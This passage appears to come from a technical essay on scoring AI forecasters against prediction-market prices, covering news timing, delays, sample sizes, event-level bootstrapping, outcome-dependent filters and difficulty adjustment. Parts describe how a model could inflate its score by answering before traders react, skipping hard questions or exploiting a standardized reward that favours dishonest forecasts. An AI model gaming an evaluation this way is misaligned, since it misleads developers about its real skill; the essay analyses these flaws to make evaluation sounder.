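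Matching times don't guarantee that the price reflects the news. At 12:10 in the example, the market has only half adjusted, and the model keeps a lead of 0.01. In a thin market, the quotes at 12:10 may date from the previous evening. A developer could require quotes updated since the report, but this would remove the markets that traders were ignoring, including some where the model had found a real error.

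*Forecast-Dojo* matches only the day, and its use of the day's average price, as noted earlier, helps the models when news arrives during the day. The size of the advantage depends on the hour. If a report moves the price by d and a fraction f of the day has already passed, a model that repeats the new price has an average lead of

f² × d².

This assumes that the new price is the true probability. If the report is equally likely to appear at any hour, the lead averages d²/3. For a move d of 20 percentage points, that is 0.013 on a yes/no question, or 0.027 on the summed Brier scale that Ye and colleagues use. GPT-5.6 Sol trailed the market by 0.048 on that scale, so the timing could hide a substantial part of a model's deficit on such days.

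Such days are also more common than usual, because the rule for choosing forecast dates gives price movement a weight of 0.7 and the day's article count only 0.3. Comparing forecasts with the day's last price would fix most of the problem, because every correctly dated article would be older than that price. Limiting the models to the previous day's articles while keeping the daily average price would instead give the market up to a day of extra news.

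### Delays, fixed times and closing prices

A forced delay gives traders time to react before the developer takes the comparison price. With a delay of 30 minutes, the 12:10 forecast is compared with the 12:40 price, and the model gains nothing from having read the report first. Polymarket uses a delay for a related purpose in some live markets. It holds any order that would trade immediately, which gives traders time to withdraw the offers that the order would take. In sports markets with a scheduled start, the delay applies only once the game has begun.

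The delay also gives the market credit for news that the model couldn't have known. If prices are accurate, this puts the model at a disadvantage equal, on average, to the variance of the price change during the delay. If a contract moves up or down by one percentage point in half an hour, the disadvantage is 0.0001 on the Brier score. If it moves by five points over a day, the disadvantage is 0.0025, nearly as much as GPT-5's lead over the market baseline in Prophet Arena. A short delay therefore matters little, except around major announcements.

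Fixed forecast times remove the model's choice of when to answer. If every forecast is due at noon, with the news and the price both frozen at noon, a model can't wait for a report and then answer before traders react. *FutureWorld* already issues its questions at a fixed hour, although it doesn't score them against a market price. A report can still come out at 11:58, too late for traders to react by noon. If relevant news arrives once a day at a random time and traders need 15 minutes to absorb it, this affects about 1% of forecasts. The forecast time needs more careful choice when news is scheduled. The US government usually publishes inflation figures at 8:30 a.m. Eastern time, so 8:35 would be a poor time to collect forecasts about them. The drawback of fixed times is that the model gets little practice in responding to breaking news.

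The closing price is the last price before trading stops. It reflects almost everything traders ever learned, so a model can't beat it by being a few minutes early. But it is a very hard standard for an early forecast. In the table, the model that perfectly judged the report trails the closing price by 0.135, because traders later learned which way the event was going. If trading continues until the outcome is known, the closing price is close to $0 or $1 and scores almost perfectly. The score gap then nearly equals the model's negative Brier score and no longer compares the model with the market.

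Some developers may prefer to use the closing price as a target, rewarding the model for forecasting close to it or for buying below it. A model that buys at $0.40 before a close of $0.55 would earn 15 cents whatever the outcome. This reduces the role of luck in the final result, but like Levy's reward, it relies on the market being correct. A model could earn it by predicting that traders will become too enthusiastic about a candidate.

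Delays and closing prices can also take away credit for skill. Suppose the 12:05 report is an 80-page court ruling instead of a headline. Everyone can download it, but traders need several hours to understand it. The model reads it in five minutes and correctly answers 0.60. By the definition used here, its lead at 12:10 is forecasting skill, because the traders had the same document. Comparing its forecast with the evening price would erase that lead. If the report were a one-line announcement, the same lead would mostly show that the model had checked the news more often.

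The developer can compare the forecast with both the 12:10 price and a later one to see how quickly traders catch up, but this won't show whether traders were slow to find the ruling or slow to understand it. A cleaner test would be to give several models the same ruling and cutoff, then compare their Brier scores. No model can gain by reading the ruling first, and models that interpret it better still score better on average.

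## Separating skill from luck and question selection

Even when a model has the same news as the market at the same moment, it can beat the market by luck. The number of questions a developer needs to rule out luck depends on how performance is measured. A badly chosen set of questions can also favour a model, no matter how many questions it contains.

### How many questions each measure needs

Suppose a contract costs $0.50 and the model correctly estimates a 55% chance that it will pay $1. If the model buys one contract, it has a 55% chance of gaining 50 cents and a 45% chance of losing 50 cents, for an average profit of 5 cents. The standard deviation of a single result is about 50 cents, ten times the average.

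A common standard is a 5% two-sided test with 80% power. Under this standard, a model with no edge has a 5% chance of a result that looks significant in either direction, and a model with the assumed edge has an 80% chance of a significant result. The number of independent questions required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ average)².

The average must be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero to count as significant, and the extra 0.84 is the margin needed for 80% of samples to reach that threshold. For the one-share profit, n is about 780.

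The Brier score gap on the same question is +0.0475 if the event happens and −0.0525 if it doesn't. The gap averages 0.0025, and its standard deviation is about 0.05, twenty times the average, so detecting it takes about 3,100 questions.

The profit identity explains the factor of four. The matching bet is a tenth of a share, with an average profit of 0.005. The score gap is that profit minus the divergence of 0.0025. The forecast and the price are known before the event, so the divergence is constant, and subtracting it halves the average without reducing the noise.

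| Correct forecast (price $0.50) | Questions needed for one-share profit | Questions needed for Brier gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| 0.55 | 780 | 3,100 |
| 0.60 | 190 | 750 |
| 0.70 | 41 | 165 |

Profit takes fewer questions to detect than a Brier gap, but it is weaker evidence of forecasting skill. A model that forecasts 0.65 when the true chance is 0.55 buys the same share as the accurate model and also needs about 780 questions to show a profit, even though it is less accurate than the market. However, a developer who stops at 780 questions has only about a 29% chance of finding a significant Brier gap for the accurate model, so failing to find one is little evidence that the model lacks skill.

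In Gu and colleagues' simulation, five of the 18 models had a score gap whose 95% interval lay above zero. For example, Claude Fable 5's gap averaged 0.0039 per forecast, with an interval from 0.0008 to 0.0073. If none of the models had any skill, the expected number passing this test by luck would be about 0.5. Five passes are hard to explain by luck, although the models shared some of their luck because they forecast many of the same events.

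Small differences between two models are harder to establish. Afifi and colleagues' trained model beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.002 on 265 questions. If the two models' forecasts were typically 15 percentage points apart, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.008, and detecting a true lead of 0.002 would take around 35,000 questions. The model's reported lead grew to 0.007 on the 104 questions priced between $0.30 and $0.70. The researchers chose this subset in advance, so it wasn't picked for its result, but 0.007 would still be only about half the standard error for this smaller set.

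### Many forecasts of the same event

These calculations assume that questions are independent. *Forecast-Dojo*, the news-archive benchmark, evaluates each model on 797 combinations of event and date, with four rollouts for each. This produces 3,188 forecasts per model but covers only 230 events, and luck in how an event turns out affects every forecast of it.

A rough formula for the effective number of forecasts is

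n ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

where k is the number of forecasts per event and ρ is the correlation between the results of two forecasts of the same event. With about 14 forecasts per event and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,188 forecasts carry as much information as about 430 independent ones.

The developer can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole events, a form of the method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw 230 events at random from the 230 in the test, allowing repeats.
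2. Include every forecast of each event drawn. An event drawn twice counts twice, and one not drawn is left out.
3. Calculate the average score gap for this sample.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Suppose a test has ten forecasts for each of 78 events, 780 in all, on contracts priced at $0.50. The average profit is 5 cents per share. Resampling individual forecasts gives a standard error of 1.8 cents, so the profit looks highly significant. If the ten bets on an event always win or lose together, resampling whole events gives a standard error of 5.6 cents, and the profit is less than one standard error above zero.

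Gu and colleagues compute their intervals by resampling events. To compare two betting strategies, they apply both to the same resampled events, so that luck affecting both equally cancels out. Ye and colleagues also resample events, in an experiment that fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate the research of a larger one. The model's summed Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749. This improvement was large enough to be clear even with 230 events, with an interval from 0.139 to 0.214.

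The margins in Ye and colleagues' main results are instead the standard deviations of the four rollout averages, typically below 0.02. They show how much a model's score changes when it answers the same questions again. All four rollouts are scored against the same outcomes, so the margins don't reflect the luck of which events happened.

When events are linked, the developer should resample them as a group rather than individually. For example, if polls underestimate one party across the country, a model that relied on them can be wrong about twenty Senate races at once, so all twenty should be kept together. Resampling by group makes the confidence intervals wider, and with only a handful of groups, the intervals will also be unreliable.

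### A month of live trading on Kalshi

In Gu and colleagues' live trial, an agent running on Gemini 3 traded in 129 Kalshi markets over 26 days in April and May 2026. It updated its forecasts every two hours and adjusted its positions with the matching bet for the Brier score. Even if the markets were independent and the agent had bet equally on each at prices near $0.50, the trial could have reliably detected only an edge of about 12 percentage points or more.

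The return of 80.33% (from $200 to $360.67) falls to 24.2% without the three best and three worst trades. If both returns are relative to the initial $200, those six trades account for about $112 of the $161 profit.

The lower figure isn't a better estimate of skill, though, because removing equal numbers of the best and worst trades takes out more profit than loss when the gains are larger than the losses. Suppose a forecaster buys ten contracts at $0.10 whose true chance is 20%, and two of them pay. She makes a profit of $1.00. Without her three best and three worst trades, she has four losing contracts left and a loss of $0.40, even though every purchase was a good one. The trimmed return does show how much the result depends on a few trades.

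The paper also reports a Sharpe ratio of 3.35, scaled up from daily returns to a year. Undoing the scaling gives

3.35 × √(26 ÷ 365) = 0.89,

so the average daily return was about 0.9 standard errors above zero. Even if the true ratio were 3.35, a test with 80% power would need about 255 days. The paper's 90% interval runs from 0.90 to 6.12, but the usual formula for independent daily returns gives roughly −3 to 10.

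The researchers attribute about 72 percentage points of the return to the score gap and 8 to divergence. In their simulation, by contrast, divergence was the larger part of the profit even for the most accurate models. The large score gap could reflect a lucky month rather than accuracy, because the forecast and the price fix the divergence before the result is known, so all the luck in a realised profit ends up in the score gap.

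The agent also earned some of its money from price changes. One contract was on whether the president would sign any executive orders between 19 and 25 April. The market price implied a 66% chance, but the agent noticed that an order in the news dated from 18 April, lowered its forecast to 31% and bought NO at $0.37. It made $19.23 on this market, about a third of it by selling before settlement. For a strategy that keeps adjusting its positions, the paper's formula measures accuracy against the next market price instead of the outcome.

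The reasoning behind that trade is better evidence of skill than the profit, because the agent found a specific mistake the market seemed to be making. The paper's other example made an even larger net gain, $45.65 on a contract about American oil reserves. But its trades took place at the end of March, outside the stated April and May period, so it may not belong to the 26-day result.

Gu and colleagues say they were testing whether the strategy could survive real spreads, fees and unfilled orders, not trying to establish reliable profits. The agent did make a profit after paying $26.31 in fees.

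### Filters that depend on the outcome

More questions reduce luck, but they can't correct a biased selection. As described earlier, *Forecast-Dojo* removes events on which the market was nearly certain of the outcome that occurred. Its appendix gives the exact rule. For each event, Ye and colleagues average

−ln(market's probability for the outcome that occurred)

over the days with enough trading, and drop the event if the average is below 0.05. That happens when the market gave the actual outcome an average probability above about 95%.

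Suppose 100 contracts always trade at $0.96, and 96 of them pay out. The rule drops those 96 and keeps the four that don't. The table compares the market's Brier score with that of an underconfident model that forecasts 0.86 every time.

| Questions scored | Market (0.96) | Model (0.86) |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| Only the four the rule keeps | 0.922 | 0.740 |

The market is more accurate on the full set, but the model looks much better on the four questions that remain.

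A second rule for selecting events probably favours the market. Ye and colleagues add up the daily changes in the market's probability for the actual outcome, ignoring their direction. They keep an event if this total is at least 50 percentage points, or if the net movement towards the actual outcome is at least 20% of the total. They would therefore keep an event whose probability rose steadily from 45% to 60%, but drop one whose probability fell steadily from 60% to 45%. This removes from the test some cases in which traders moved the wrong way, and may also exaggerate how much the market's forecasts improve as events approach their end.

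Together, the two rules cut the evaluation events from 423 to 378 and the training events from 1,965 to 1,777. The rules' net effect on the comparison with the market isn't clear. The researchers could measure it by scoring the market and the models on the 45 removed evaluation events.

This bias doesn't cancel within a GRPO group, because it changes which outcomes the model is trained on. If the training set leaves out many of the cases in which strong evidence pointed to the correct outcome, the model learns to give strong evidence too little weight.

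Afifi and colleagues avoid this by filtering only on the price at the information cutoff. Their range of $0.10 to $0.90 excludes all 100 contracts at $0.96, including the four that failed, and keeps contracts at $0.85 whether or not they pay out. The test doesn't cover near-certain events, but its comparison with the market is fair for the rest. Their other filter requires at least $5,000 of trading volume. If that figure includes trades made after the cutoff, it could depend slightly on the outcome, since surprising events attract traders.

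The timing of an exclusion also matters. In their live trial, Gu and colleagues excluded markets on whether someone would mention a particular word or topic, because earlier tests had shown that models forecast them badly. This is legitimate if the rule is set before trading starts, though the result then applies only to the remaining kinds of market. They also dropped a market on the month's "top AI model" because its rules didn't name a ranking. Excluding a market for unclear rules is harmless if done before the outcome is known, but doing so after a loss would make the results misleading.

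### Letting the model choose its questions

A model that can skip questions can improve its average score by answering only the easy ones. Suppose half the questions have a 98% chance of resolving yes and half have a 50% chance. A forecaster who reports these probabilities averages a Brier score of 0.135 on all the questions, but 0.02 if she answers only the 98% ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out this problem for a forecasting site where people choose their own questions.

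Comparing a forecaster with a fixed baseline doesn't correct for question selection. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes a skill score that measures a forecaster's improvement over someone who always says 0.5, as a share of that person's score. A forecaster who answers only questions where one outcome is 98% likely, and says 98% each time, gets a skill score of 92%. She would get zero against a baseline that changes with each question, such as the market price, if that price were also 98%.

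A model can improve even its score gap with the market by choosing which questions to answer. Suppose it beats the market by 0.01 on 100 questions and trails it by 0.02 on another 200. It averages −0.01 if it answers all of them and +0.01 if it answers only the first 100. Knowing which questions to skip is valuable to a trader, but the +0.01 average doesn't show how well the model forecasts in general.

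The simplest remedy is to require every model to answer every question in a fixed set. The developer also has to set the end date in advance, since stopping after a good week is another way of selecting questions. Some answers will still be missing, so the developer needs a default score for them.

*ForecastBench* (2024) is a benchmark that regularly issues new questions, giving language models 1,000 at a time. If a model skips a question, it is assigned the crowd's forecast from the due date for questions taken from a forecasting platform or market, and a forecast of 0.5 for questions built from datasets. A model that usually does worse than the crowd can therefore improve its score by skipping platform and market questions, as it could if abstaining counted as a score gap of zero. *ForecastBench* reports that top models answer every question, so the defaults don't affect them.

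Forecasters can also skip the early part of a question and join when the answer is clearer. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), a late starter receives the median score of their experimental group for each day missed. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the median Brier score is 0.40 on each of the first 90. Someone who joins on day 91 and scores 0.10 a day averages 0.37 instead of 0.10. This removes most of the reward for waiting, but a forecaster who is worse than the median still benefits from starting late.

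Scores also mix forecasting with reliability when unusable answers are given a default forecast. *Forecast-Dojo* replaces each unusable answer with equal probabilities for all outcomes. When GPT-5.6 Sol could carry a notebook from one date to the next, its summed Brier score improved from 0.554 to 0.546, but its share of unusable answers also fell, from 4.49% to 0.53%. Where it gave usable answers both with and without the notebook, its score was 0.001 worse with the notebook. The notebook helped the model finish its answers but didn't improve its forecasts.

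### Adjusting for difficulty

A fixed set isn't possible when models answer at different times. *ForecastBench* issues about 500 questions every two weeks, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, so a model released this year can't answer last year's questions fairly. The benchmark therefore adjusts each Brier score for difficulty:

adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty.

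The difficulty of a dataset question is estimated from the scores of all the forecasting methods on the benchmark. In an invented example, an easy question has a difficulty of 0.05, a hard one 0.25, and the average is 0.15.

| Model | Question answered | Brier score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| B | Hard | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Model A has the better raw score, but it did slightly worse than expected on an easy question. Model B did better than expected on a hard one, so it ranks ahead after the adjustment.

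*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* uses an older method that subtracts the average score on each question and divides by the standard deviation. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* does the same for each question and day. Used as a training reward, this standardized score could favour a dishonest forecast, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation can. Subtracting an estimate of question difficulty that the model's own forecast doesn't affect avoids this problem. Standardizing also makes an expert look average on a question that only experts answered.

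In March 2026, *ForecastBench* switched its leaderboard to an index,

100 × (1 − √average adjusted score),

which counts a negative average as zero. The index is easier to read, and with thousands of questions the square root barely changes the incentives. It would be a bad reward for a single forecast. On one question of average difficulty, the square root turns the squared error into the absolute error, which isn't a proper score.

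Difficulty adjustment also can't show how a model would do on subjects it avoids. If a model answers only basketball questions and does better than expected on them, its adjusted score will be good even if it knows nothing about elections. Developers can check for this by comparing models on the questions they all answered, though this leaves a smaller sample.
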